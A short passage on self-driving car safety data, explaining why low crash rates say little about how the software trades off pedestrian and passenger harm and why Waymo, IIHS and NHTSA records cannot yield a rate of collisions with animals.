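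A low crash rate also doesn't show how the software weighs harm to a pedestrian against harm to a passenger, since a car that drives slowly and leaves people plenty of room will hit few of them whatever reward it was trained on.

Neither Waymo's nor the IIHS's breakdown of crashes by type has a category for animals. Individual reports to NHTSA mention animals, but since June 2025 the agency has required reports of minor crashes only when property damage reaches a minimum level, and hitting a cat may cause no damage. Some of these collisions still appear in the records, since Waymo reported the death of the cat KitKat after that change. Calculating a rate would require a complete count, and comparing it with human drivers would require a similar figure for them.
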